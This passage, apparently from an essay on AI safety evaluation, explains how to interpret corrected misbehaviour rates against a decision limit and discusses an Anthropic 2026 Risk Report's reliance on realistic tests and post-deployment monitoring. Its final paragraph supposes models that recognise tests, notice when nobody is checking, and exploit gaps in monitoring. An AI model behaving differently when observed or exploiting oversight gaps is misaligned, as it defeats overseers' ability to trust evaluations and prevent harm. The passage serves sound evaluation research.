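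A better rule would compare the range of corrected rates with the limit relevant to the decision. In the example above, the range of 2% to 8% includes the 5% limit, so the evaluator should withhold a verdict. If further experiments showed that *a* was at most 18%, the top of the range would fall to 4.0% under the same assumptions about *e*, and the evaluator could conclude that the model was below the limit.

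When an evaluator withholds a verdict, the developer has to base its decision on other evidence. According to Kumari, Anthropic says in its August 2026 Risk Report that it will keep making its tests more realistic, for example by starting scenarios from real internal transcripts. It also intends to maintain lines of argument, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment, that don't depend on realistic behavioural tests.

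This is sensible, because monitoring observes real use directly and needs no correction for differences between a test and deployment. But the original problem can also affect monitoring, since a model that can silently recognise a test might also notice when nobody is checking its work. The same Risk Report acknowledges that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps in monitoring. Monitoring also produces most of its evidence after release, so it can't replace a test for misbehaviour that would do serious harm the first time it occurred.
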